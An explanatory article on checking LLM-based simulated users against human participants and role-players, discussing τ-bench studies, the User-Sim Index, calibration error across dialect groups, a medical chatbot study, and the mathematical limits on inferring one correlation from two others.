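# Validating simulated users against people who role-play them

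## What is a simulated user, and who can it be checked against?

A simulated user is a language model instructed to act as a person using an AI system. Developers build simulated users to test chatbots and agents (here, programs that can act as well as talk, e.g., by issuing a refund). These systems work through conversation, so a test needs someone to talk to them, and a language model can play the customer, patient or student.

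A developer can apply the results to real people only to the extent that the simulated user behaves as they would. Researchers therefore compare simulated users with human participants. In some studies, the participants belong to the group being simulated. In others, they are paid crowdworkers who act out the same description the model received. A simulation may agree with these crowdworkers without resembling the people both are imitating.

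### From a profile to a conversation

Simulated users are older than today's language models. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) divides them into agenda-based simulators, which work through a list of goals using hand-written rules; neural simulators, which learn from records of user behaviour; and simulators that run on large language models. Agenda-based simulators are transparent, but someone who knows the domain has to write the rules. Neural simulators need plenty of data and are harder to interpret. Simulators that run on large language models can start from a written description.

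That description, called the profile, can give an age, a group, a situation, a goal, or some mixture of these. Suppose an online shop wants to know whether its customer-service agent serves older customers with low vision well. Low vision is an impairment that glasses or contact lenses cannot correct. These customers are the target group, the real people the test results should apply to. The shop's developers write a profile: "You are 70 years old and have low vision. You bought a kettle last week and want to return it."

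*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, turns profiles of this sort into conversations by putting the profile in the system prompt, the standing instruction that a language model receives before anything else. The model writes an opening message. Each time the agent replies, the program adds the reply to the chat history, and the model writes its next message from the profile and the history, until it produces a stop signal. Like a real customer, the simulated one cannot see the agent's database lookups. The model's words are generated partly at random, so a second run from the same profile gives a differently worded conversation about the same kettle. Anything the simulated customer does that reflects age or eyesight has to come from the two sentences in the profile, the chat so far or the model's training.

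Profiles can be much less or much more detailed than this one. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares the profile "a human user" with descriptions that fit the scenario, such as an adult with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a test of coding systems, gives the model playing the user a full document of what the user wants and a separate persona for how to ask for it, such as someone who is vague or who keeps changing their mind. The profiles of "digital twins" are among the most detailed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes them as models that receive one person's past survey answers and interview transcripts.

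### Why evaluators use them

The main attraction of simulated users is their low cost. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) allowed a human participant 35 to 40 minutes to finish four retail tasks, and a developer who changes the agent every week cannot easily pay for that much human time repeatedly. Simulated users also make it easier to repeat a test. Yao and colleagues ran the same scenario many times to see whether an agent succeeds every time or only sometimes. A human participant would already know how the conversation goes after the first run.

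Simulation can also spare people harm. *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025) combines artificial users with assessments by psychotherapists, which lets developers look for faults before a depressed teenager uses the chatbot. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue against replacing people with models in most cases, but they accept that there may be a case for simulation where a study would expose participants to distressing content.

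These advantages don't depend on the simulation being accurate, and a tool can be released before anyone has checked it. *PersonaEval* (2026), a system that simulates users of surveys, chatbots and websites, leaves comparison with real users' behaviour to future work. Other checks only compare a simulation with its written persona. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) separates these from evaluations that compare a simulation with matched human behaviour. A simulated customer with low vision who mentions her magnifying glass in every message would do well when compared with her written persona, whether or not real people with low vision talk like that.

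In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) gave vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, the profiles of 56 real readers with low vision. Each profile stated the smallest letters the reader could identify on an eye chart. Google's Gemini followed its instructions closely, stopping within one chart line of the stated figure for 50 of the 56 readers. But many people with low vision can identify single letters at a size at which they cannot read sentences, and no model predicted the readers' actual limits better than copying the number from the profile did.

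### The people on the other side

Two things about a human participant can be real or pretended. One is the identity: the participant has low vision, or acts as if they had. An identity of the second sort is an assigned identity. The other is the goal: the participant wants to return something they bought, or a researcher has handed them the return as a task, which makes it an assigned goal. A study can have either, both or neither. For the customer with the kettle, the combinations come out like this:

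| | Has a purchase of their own to return | Received the return as a task |
|---|---|---|
| **Is about 70 and has low vision** | How the target group acts when the need is real | How the target group reads, writes and copes with the agent when the refund is not theirs |
| **Pretends to be 70 with low vision** | An outsider's idea of the customer, with a real wish for the refund | An outsider's idea of both the customer and the errand |

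The shop wants to know what is in the upper left cell. The closest studies mostly ask people questions and do not watch them run errands. *Not There Yet* (Natalie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 40 people with low vision about what they perceived in images, then tested whether a model could reproduce their answers. Wang and colleagues asked people from 16 demographic groups questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. The answers group members give when speaking for themselves are called in-group responses. They involve no pretence, but answering a survey is still a different task from trying to get a refund.

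The study by Seshadri and colleagues belongs in the upper right cell. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, grouped them by age, dialect or country, and gave them shopping errands, such as exchanging a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one. They removed names and personality cues from the instructions and asked participants to "converse as you normally would". Participants used their own dialect to carry out an errand they had been assigned. In the kettle example, this kind of comparison would measure whether the simulation writes, reads and misunderstands as older people with low vision do. It would be much weaker evidence of how long they persist when the agent refuses, because nobody in the study has lost any money.

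The role-player, in the lower right cell, acts out an identity or a goal that is not their own. For example, a sighted 30-year-old reads the kettle profile and types what she supposes a customer with low vision would type. Researchers call it out-group imitation when someone speaks as a member of a group they don't belong to. Wang and colleagues collected both imitations and in-group responses to see which of the two the models' answers resemble. If the simulation matches the 30-year-old's responses, the shop has learned that the model portrays customers with low vision much as a sighted adult does. Both portrayals may be accurate, but the shop can't determine that from this comparison.

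Whether a participant counts as a role-player in this sense depends on the claim. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 crowdworkers in the United States play customers with assigned errands. Most of them are presumably group members with an assigned goal if the claim is about American adults who shop online, but nearly all would be outsiders if it is about 70-year-olds with low vision. Instructions can also assign a customer's circumstances, mood and manner, as in one by Yao and colleagues that describes the customer as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

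People who role-play an assigned identity don't have to rely on imagination alone. *Simulating Visibility and Reading Performance in Low Vision* (Xiong, Lei and colleagues, 2021) showed 36 sighted young adults text through a digital filter that removed the detail a given eye condition would hide, and compared their reading with that of 58 people with low vision. The two groups matched well on the smallest print they could read, but the sighted readers were about 17 per cent faster than people whose disease spared the centre of the retina and about 32 per cent faster than those whose disease did not. So although the physical simulation reproduced part of the impairment itself, it was a poorer reference standard (the data a researcher treats as correct) for speed than for print size.

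Experts differ from other references because they need not act as the customer. A low-vision specialist could read the kettle transcripts and say whether the customer seems real. Hullman and colleagues list such appraisals of "face validity", along with lay judges' ratings of believability, among the common ways of vouching for a simulation. An expert may well catch an absurdity, such as a customer who cannot see well but quotes the small print on the box. But the shop gets only a judgement of plausibility, with no human behaviour to compare with the model's.

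### Validity, reliability and correlation

A measurement is valid if it supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so the same simulation can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers matched human ones in how often they completed the task and how many turns they took, but they chose different products and reported less satisfaction and trust. A shop could perhaps use those simulated shoppers to estimate the length of its chats, but not to learn whether its customers leave happy.

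Reliability means getting the same result again. Seshadri and colleagues test validity separately from "robustness", which is whether results hold when a different language model plays the user. A simulated 70-year-old who asks for larger print in every run is perfectly reliable, but may still misrepresent how 70-year-olds behave.

People don't always give the same answers twice, which limits how accurately anything can predict them. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Park and colleagues built simulations of about 1,000 people from interviews, then divided each simulation's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. On a large social survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own. If a person repeats 80 per cent of their answers, a simulation at that level would match 68 per cent of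 them (0.85 × 0.80).

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. At 1 they lie on a rising straight line, at 0 they have no linear relation, and at −1 they lie on a falling straight line. Chen used it in a task where viewers chose the better of two line breaks for each of 30 subtitled television frames. When Chen split the human viewers into two halves, the halves' choices correlated at 0.84 across the frames, so people agreed fairly well about which frames had an obvious answer. When two of the models chose under the viewers' profiles, their choices correlated with people's at 0.05 and 0.14, a gap too large to be explained by noise in the human data. Simulated figures can also correlate perfectly with real ones and still be wrong, as they would if every simulated customer needed exactly five more messages than the real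 one.

Matching a group's average is also much easier than matching individuals. Suppose four customers with low vision need 4, 6, 10 and 12 messages to return their kettles, and the simulation gives 8 for each of them. The average is right, but if the shop's agent cuts people off after ten messages, one of the four real customers fails and none of the simulated ones does. Chen found a similar gap with the 56 readers. When the vision loss was put into the image with a filter instead of described in words, five of seven models came within about one eye-chart line of the readers' average limit. For individual readers, all seven did worse than the rule of copying the eye-chart figure, by one to two lines. The filter used only two numbers about each person's sight, and it could not show, for instance, damage to the centre of vision that makes sentences harder to read than single letters.

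### Why the reference is so often a role-player

People who match a simulated user's profile can be hard to recruit. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021), a survey of papers from two leading conferences, reports a median of 13 participants per paper for blind and low-vision people and 153 for crowdworkers. *Toward Inclusion and Accessibility in Visualization Research* (2022) reports that finding disabled participants took much longer than expected and that many dropped out. Seshadri and colleagues wanted about 40 people in each group but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. People who are 70, have low vision and currently want a refund are even rarer.

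Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because 430 of the 477 papers with user studies in the same survey of accessibility research included people with disabilities or older adults. Researchers working on AI tools seem to try less hard to recruit such participants. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) found at least one visually impaired participant in only 16 of the 85 papers it assessed on this point, and some of the others tested on blindfolded sighted people. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) likewise finds many studies in which authors, students or developers stand in for the end users.

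Assigning people a goal means they don't have to reveal a real order, address or card number, and Seshadri and colleagues could class their study as minimal risk. Assigning them an identity is ethically more troublesome. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites research in which people mistook brief simulations of disability for lived experience, or came away with a lower opinion of what disabled people can do.

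The strongest scientific reason for using role-players is control. Zhou and colleagues could give people and models the same 165 tasks and the same agent, so that only the user changed. Real customers don't all have the same kettle and the same order history. Researchers who study search engines met this problem long ago, and *The Role of the Task Topic in Web Search* (2018) credits Pia Borlund with a widely known answer, the simulated work task, which is a cover story that gives a participant a reason to search under fairly controlled conditions. Borlund's method requires the test persons to be potential users of the system, according to *Optical character recognition quality affects perceived usefulness of historical newspaper clippings* (2022). A shop could meet that requirement by giving the kettle story to 70-year-olds with low vision. Giving it to whichever crowdworkers are available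 would preserve control without meeting the requirement. Zhou and colleagues also note that even playing an ordinary customer differs from pursuing a genuine need.

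## What have checks against role-players found?

Some researchers have replaced the simulated users in a test with people. Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. did this with τ-bench, a customer-service test by Yao et al., and an Oxford-led team did it with medical advice. In all three studies, the people worked from scenarios written by someone else. The simulated users differed from the people in every study, but some of the differences depend on the test's criteria for an agent's success.

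### How τ-bench scores a conversation

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. Each task starts with an instruction for the customer. In one shop task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. A language model plays Davis.

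The agent can't see this instruction. It has 15 software tools for looking up and changing the shop's records, and a written policy, under which customers can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. It has to find out what Davis wants, notice that the policy rules out doing both, tell her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then record the return.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state, in which the bottle's return is the only change. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise, however pleasant or annoying the conversation was.

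This scoring needs tasks with a single right outcome, so Yao and colleagues kept rewriting the instructions until trial runs with a language model showed no remaining ambiguity. As a result, if a person playing Davis forgets about the bottle and asks only for the exchange, the agent scores 0 even though it did what the customer asked.

Yao and colleagues also measured how consistently an agent completes the same task. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task in all eight of eight attempts was about 25 per cent. The same model simulates the customer in all eight attempts, from the same instruction. The eight customers differ in wording, but probably much less in patience or memory than eight people would.

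Later tests have kept the simulated customer. In τ²-bench, the successor that *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the customer can also operate some tools, as people do when they call technical support. *T1-Bench* (2026), which covers a wider range of services, also uses a simulated customer instead of a person.

### 451 people play the customer

Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with their crowdworkers, three conversations per task, and with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. Participants saw the customer's instruction and some role-playing rules beside a chat window, and ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished. They then filled in a survey about whether the agent had succeeded and how the conversation had felt.

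The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in 77.8 per cent of conversations with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call these simulators an "easy mode" for agents, and the way the simulators write may explain why. GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0 per cent of its messages, compared with 15.3 per cent for people. Only 1.0 per cent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's messages. In a task about returning an air purifier, the participant answered a request for identification with only a name and postcode, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote complete sentences, readily confirmed the order number and refund method, thanked the agent and finished in three turns.

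A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic, either. Four of the simulators were models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. One model sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

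The measured success rate depends heavily on the scoring method. In the survey, participants considered the task a success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the program had scored 0. The agent may have found an acceptable solution that the task's author had not foreseen in some of these conversations, while in others participants may have overlooked the agent's mistake because the order wasn't theirs.

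### The User-Sim Index and its human ceiling

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of six scores. Four concern behaviour: the customer's style of writing, how much information they give and when, how they handle uncertainty and clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each of these averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages, and each measure gets a score from this formula:

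score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

M is the simulator's figure, H is the human figure, and min(M, H) is the smaller of the two. Equal figures score 100. GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48 (200 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3), and its share of very short messages scores about 7 (200 × 1.0 ÷ 30.0). The other two scores measure how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator follow its success rates with people, and how closely the model's survey ratings match the participants'.

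The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of participants with one another, the groups scored 92.7, which is the best result a simulator could be expected to reach.

The overall score is an average of six scores, so it can hide large differences between them. DeepSeek came close to the ceiling in its reactions to problems (87.6 against 93.5) but was far below it in writing style (45.1 against 87.4). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall. Yet across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rate with Claude differed from its success rate with people by an average of 8.1 percentage points, the same as the difference between two groups of people. A developer who only wants to predict success rates might reasonably choose Claude over DeepSeek.

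Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct a simulator's faults by changing its instructions. On 50 of the tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people on those tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the 6 per cent for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

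The ceiling of 92.7 comes from three batches of crowdworkers recruited from the same platform and given the same instructions. Their agreement shows that the procedure is reliable, so a fourth batch would probably behave much like the first three, but it can't show that the procedure is valid, because every batch was role-playing. If travellers who had really lost a flight complained twice as often as people pretending to have lost one, all three batches would show half the true rate of complaint and still agree with one another.

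Selecting conversations may have raised the ceiling further. Zhou and colleagues kept only those in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey thoughtfully. In a trial on 51 conversations that one of the researchers had labelled, GPT-5 accepted 36, of which 34 were good, and rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. Some screening is sensible because some crowdworkers are careless, but it favours people who stick to their part. The remaining participants are therefore likely to resemble one another more than an unscreened group would. Zhou and colleagues list role-play among their study's limitations, although they also call the participants "real users".

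### Real dialects, assigned errands

Seshadri and colleagues asked instead whether the same simulated customer represents some groups better than others. Their participants kept their own identity and dialect while running an assigned errand. The Americans among them were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. GPT-4o was the agent throughout.

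To choose the errands, the researchers ran each of the 115 shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. This sorted the tasks into six levels, from those that failed every time to those that succeeded every time, and the researchers took three tasks from each level. They then measured the difference between people and simulation with expected calibration error. The measure comes from work on classifiers, where it shows whether predictions made with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. Here it is

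ECE = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

where h is the agent's success rate with people at one level of difficulty, s is its success rate with simulated customers at that level, and w is the share of the human conversations that fell there. An error of 0 means that the two rates are the same at every level.

The vertical bars, which turn every difference into a positive number, matter because the simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On the tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans. On those where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with Americans. In a plain average, the underestimate of 30.8 points and the overestimate of 21.0 would largely cancel out, but expected calibration error adds them up.

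| American participants | Agent's success rate (%) | Expected calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.2 | 15.1 |
| Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, aged 55 or over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, aged 55 or over | 33.4 | 20.5 |

The lower rows show that the agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English clearly worse than speakers of Standard American English, and that the simulation was also less accurate for them. A developer who saw only the top row would think that the simulation was moderately wrong about Americans. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. Among participants aged 55 or over, the gap in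 success rates was almost 19 points, although that comparison rests on few speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The pooled human success rate also depends on the mix of participants. With simulated customers, the agent's average success rate on the 18 tasks was 50 per cent. If nine in ten participants had spoken Standard American English, the pooled human rate would have been about 49.5 per cent (0.9 × 50.6 + 0.1 × 39.4), and the simulation would have looked very accurate on average.

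Part of the calibration error probably comes from sorting the tasks by only five runs each, not from simulated customers being unlike people. A task that the agent really completes one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some tasks were therefore at the bottom level by chance, and the agent could be expected to complete them some of the time with people. Likewise, some tasks were at the top level by chance. An error of 11.7 is therefore weaker evidence against the simulated customers than it looks. Chance in sorting the tasks can't easily explain the difference between the dialects, though, because Seshadri and colleagues compared both groups with the same simulated results.

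Results for participants aged 18 to 34 in other countries are another reason not to rely on average success. The agent succeeded 46.2 per cent of the time with young Indians, close to the 49.2 per cent for young speakers of Standard American English, but the calibration error was 18.9 for the Indians and 13.0 for the Americans. The simulation was about right on how often the agent would succeed with Indian users but more often wrong about which tasks it would succeed on.

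When Seshadri and colleagues made the simulated customer less polite by telling it to use words like "please" sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. The change also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty, so some of these shifts may again be noise.

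The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5 per cent of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0 per cent and 62.2 per cent respectively. They interpret this as evidence that simulation hides misunderstandings that occur in real use. That is plausible, but assigned errands also create misunderstandings. In one task, the customer has $1,131 left on a card and an order that costs more than $1,160. The instruction lists what to ask for first and several fallbacks to try in turn if the agent refuses. People with their own order and card would know what they wanted without having to remember a list.

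### Acting out an illness

The Oxford study carried role-play further by assigning participants both an identity and a goal. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by three doctors. In one, the participant is "playing the part of" a 20-year-old man with a sudden, severe headache, with details of his studies and medical history. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Most consulted one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers recruited a sample that resembled the British population, but the patient's age, sex, history and symptoms all came from the scenario.

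When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models behind the chatbots, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants using those models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, worse than the control group. Much of the information was lost in the conversations. Of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, 16 began with an incomplete description of the problem, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Two participants described the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to one and rest in a dark room to the other.

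Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases. They also varied much less than the participants did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, each repeated ten times, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

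The simulation mostly didn't show which scenarios people find hard. If it had, it could have been useful even though it was too successful overall. For people using GPT-4o, a 10-point increase in simulated accuracy at choosing a course of action went with an increase of only 3.3 points in human accuracy, give or take 2.5. With the other two chatbots, the relationship was too uncertain to distinguish from none, and for naming conditions there was no sign of a relationship with any chatbot. But with only ten scenarios, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed.

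Real patients might succeed more or less often than the participants did. Someone with a real headache knows how suddenly it began and doesn't have to pick that fact out of a page of text, but may be too frightened to describe it well. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out urgency and stress.

### Shoppers and writers who play themselves

In two other studies, people kept their own identity and had some say over the goal. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, paid 897 people to look for clothes with a chatbot that recommends products. The researchers chose the type of clothing, such as footwear, and asked participants to follow their own tastes but to "pretend that you are shopping for yourself". Participants therefore had real preferences but only pretended to want to buy. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports a second collection of conversations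 under the same instruction.

Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish these conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99 per cent of the time on conversations not used in training. Even a crude classifier that used only single words and pairs of words reached 92 per cent. Variation among people alone does not explain this, because two random sets of 300 human conversations differed significantly on only one of 11 measures of behaviour, whereas the simulators differed from people on most of them. As with the User-Sim Index, though, the people in that baseline were all pretending to need new clothes.

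Participants talked to either a helpful chatbot or one that the researchers had deliberately made confusing. Simulators that had learned only from conversations with the helpful chatbot still showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations when they talked to the confusing one, as people did. A simulator that worked from written instructions alone adapted less realistically.

The same study gives a small example of outsiders agreeing more with each other than with the person they are judging. After each conversation, participants rated their own satisfaction. A language model and a group of outside human raters then tried to infer it from the transcript. Meshi and colleagues compared the ratings using Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two raters put a pair of items in the same order. The correlation with participants' own ratings was only 0.165 for the model and 0.155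 for the outside raters, but the model and the outside raters correlated with each other at 0.579. A researcher who had checked the model only against outside raters would have concluded that it judged satisfaction fairly well.

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) obtained the most favourable results for simulation. They paid 107 crowdworkers to work with AI assistants on mathematics problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts. The workers acted as themselves and had some choice of goal. They picked a mathematics problem from a list of 1,000, and could write about a topic of their own, such as a grandmother's biscuit recipe. However, probably few of them needed the mathematics problem solved.

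Dou and colleagues tested whether simulated users would rank nine assistants as people had. They compared average ratings for 27 combinations of assistant and type of task, using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rank orders. With a basic simulator, the correlations were 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. These rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator had a detailed profile of the worker it was imitating. A simulator is evidently somewhat useful for telling good assistants from bad ones even if it doesn't write like a person.

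The higher figures may be inflated because Dou and colleagues drew the profiles from the same conversations whose ratings they wanted to reproduce. In mathematics, the most successful profile described how the worker interacted, including how often they asked for clarification. A student may ask for clarification because the tutor explained things badly, in which case the profile contains a clue to the tutor's rating. A fairer test would take the profile from one conversation and use it to predict the ratings of another.

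### What a mismatch establishes

Zhou, Seshadri, Bean and their colleagues kept the AI system and the task the same and changed only who played the user. If the simulated user then behaves differently from the people, the difference must come from how the model handles the instructions, not from the task or the system. The model's developer can measure this fault without finding real customers, such as people who want a refund.

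The mismatch would be harmless only if the simulator matched real users and the role-players did not. This is hard to believe for politeness, because customers with their own money at stake would have to be about three times as polite as the people playing them. It is more plausible for mistakes, because people can make mistakes on an assigned errand that they would never make on one of their own. A simulated customer who makes fewer mistakes than crowdworkers may therefore be closer to real customers in that respect.

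Role-players are useful for rejecting simulators, as long as the developer chooses measures that pretending is unlikely to affect much. The shop that wants to test its agent on older customers with low vision could start by giving the kettle profile to ordinary crowdworkers. If the simulated customer apologises in half of its messages and never sends a short one, and no group of people given the same profile behaves like that, the shop can fix or discard the simulator before paying to recruit anyone with low vision.

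## What follows mathematically when a simulation agrees with role-players?

Suppose the shop's simulated customer behaves much like the crowdworkers who play the same profile. Call the simulation S, the role-players R and the group members M. What we can infer from this about how well S matches M depends on how well R matches M and on whether S and R make the same mistakes.

### How two correlations limit a third

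Take 30 errands, such as returning a kettle or changing an address. For each errand, the shop could record the average number of messages that S, R and M send before they finish or give up. Write r(S,R) for the correlation between the simulation's 30 figures and the role-players' 30 figures. The correlations r(S,R) and r(R,M) then set limits on r(S,M):

r(S,M) = r(S,R) × r(R,M) ± √((1 − r(S,R)²) × (1 − r(R,M)²))

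The minus sign gives the lowest possible value and the plus sign the highest. If the simulation correlates with the role-players at 0.8, and the role-players correlate with the members at 0.6, the product and the square root are both 0.48. The simulation's correlation with the members can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.96.

| r(S,R) | r(R,M) | Lowest r(S,M) | Highest r(S,M) |
|---|---|---|---|
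| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.58 |

The last row is the most worrying for the shop, because an excellent match with poor role-players rules out a good match with the members. If the shop has no data from members, r(R,M) could be anything, so r(S,M) could be too.

*When is correlation transitive?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, derives the limits by splitting each list of figures in two. First, rescale the three lists so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, which doesn't change their correlations. Part of the simulation's list then rises and falls with the role-players' list, and the remainder, U, has no correlation with it:

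S = r(S,R) × R + √(1 − r(S,R)²) × U

The members' list splits in the same way, with a remainder V. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging over the errands gives

r(S,M) = r(S,R) × r(R,M) + √((1 − r(S,R)²) × (1 − r(R,M)²)) × r(U,V)

The limits follow because r(U,V) must lie between −1 and 1. This correlation measures whether the simulation departs from the role-players in the same direction as the members do, and neither r(S,R) nor r(R,M) gives any information about that.

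The simulation's figures (S) and the members' figures (M) can be uncorrelated even when the role-players' figures (R) correlate at 0.8 with S and 0.6 with M. Suppose the role-players' figures mix a cliché about low vision with some real insight into which errands are hard, and the cliché is uncorrelated with the real difficulty. The simulation reproduces only the cliché, while the members' figures reflect only the real difficulty. If R = 0.8 × S + 0.6 × M when all three sets of figures are standardized, the correlations are exactly those above.

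The cliché explains 64 per cent (0.8²) of the variation in the role-players' figures and the real difficulty explains 36 per cent (0.6²), which adds up to exactly 100 per cent. If the shares added up to more than that, the two ingredients would have to overlap, and S and M would have to correlate positively. So when r(S,R) and r(R,M) are both positive, r(S,M) is certain to be positive only if r(S,R)² + r(R,M)² is greater than 1. If the two correlations are equal, each has to exceed about 0.707. That is high for behavioural data, since social scientists already consider 0.3 quite strong, according to the same essay.

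Below this threshold, the third correlation can be negative. Good Morning America describes a baseball example that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Among New York Yankees players, triples correlated positively with base hits, and base hits correlated positively with home runs, but triples correlated negatively with home runs.

The formula is easier to picture as a sum of angles. If each rescaled list is an arrow, the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them. The correlation is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A correlation of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, and 0.6 is about 53 degrees. If S and M lie on opposite sides of R, they are 90 degrees apart and their correlation is 0. If they lie on the same side, they are only 16 degrees apart and their correlation is 0.96. Every further stand-in between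 a test and the people it is about adds another angle. Castano, Paksoy and Zhang (2014) write the limits as the cosines of the sum and the difference of two angles in *Angles, triangle inequalities, correlation matrices and metric-preserving and subadditive functions*.

The same limits hold for Spearman's correlation, according to Piérard, whose *Toolkit* includes an online calculator for them. They also hold for Kendall's tau, so they apply to the satisfaction ratings that Meshi and colleagues compared. The model's agreement with the shoppers was 0.165, but it could have been anywhere between about −0.72 and 0.90, given the model's agreement with the outside raters (0.579) and the outside raters' agreement with the shoppers (0.155).

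Someone who knows only the two correlations could reasonably guess that the third is their product, here 0.09. *When is correlation transitive?* proves that if the three arrows point in random directions, apart from the two known angles, the third correlation equals the product on average. But the shop also knows that its simulation and its role-players worked from the same written profile, while the members worked from none, so some of the agreement between S and R may come from the profile's wording.

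The limits also assume that both correlations describe the same errands and the same kinds of people. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) works out how high two correlations, possibly from different studies, must be to guarantee a given third one. The guarantee doesn't hold if one study used crowdworkers as role-players and the other used students. Chance also widens the range. With 30 errands, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8. If r(R,M) is really 0.3, the lower limit in the second row of the table falls from 0 to about −0.33.

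### The triangle inequality

Correlation ignores constant differences, so the shop may prefer to measure a distance, such as the average gap between two sets of figures. Distances obey the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through R can't be shorter than the direct route from S to M:

d(S,M) ≤ d(S,R) + d(R,M)

The distance between the simulation and the members, d(S,M), also can't be smaller than the difference between d(S,R) and d(R,M). If the simulation differs from the role-players by an average of 1 message per errand, and the role-players differ from the members by 4, then the simulation differs from the members by between 3 and 5. In this case, the simulation's close match with the role-players proves that it is wrong about the members.

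The quantity 1 − r is 0 for perfect correlation and grows as the correlation falls, but it isn't a true distance because it can violate the triangle inequality, which says that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Cook (2023), in *Cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality*, gives an example in which the two shorter legs are 0.0849 and 0.1437, which add up to 0.2286, but the direct route is 0.3562. The square root of 1 − r obeys the inequality. In Cook's example, the legs become 0.29 and 0.38, which add up to 0.67, and the direct route becomes 0.60.

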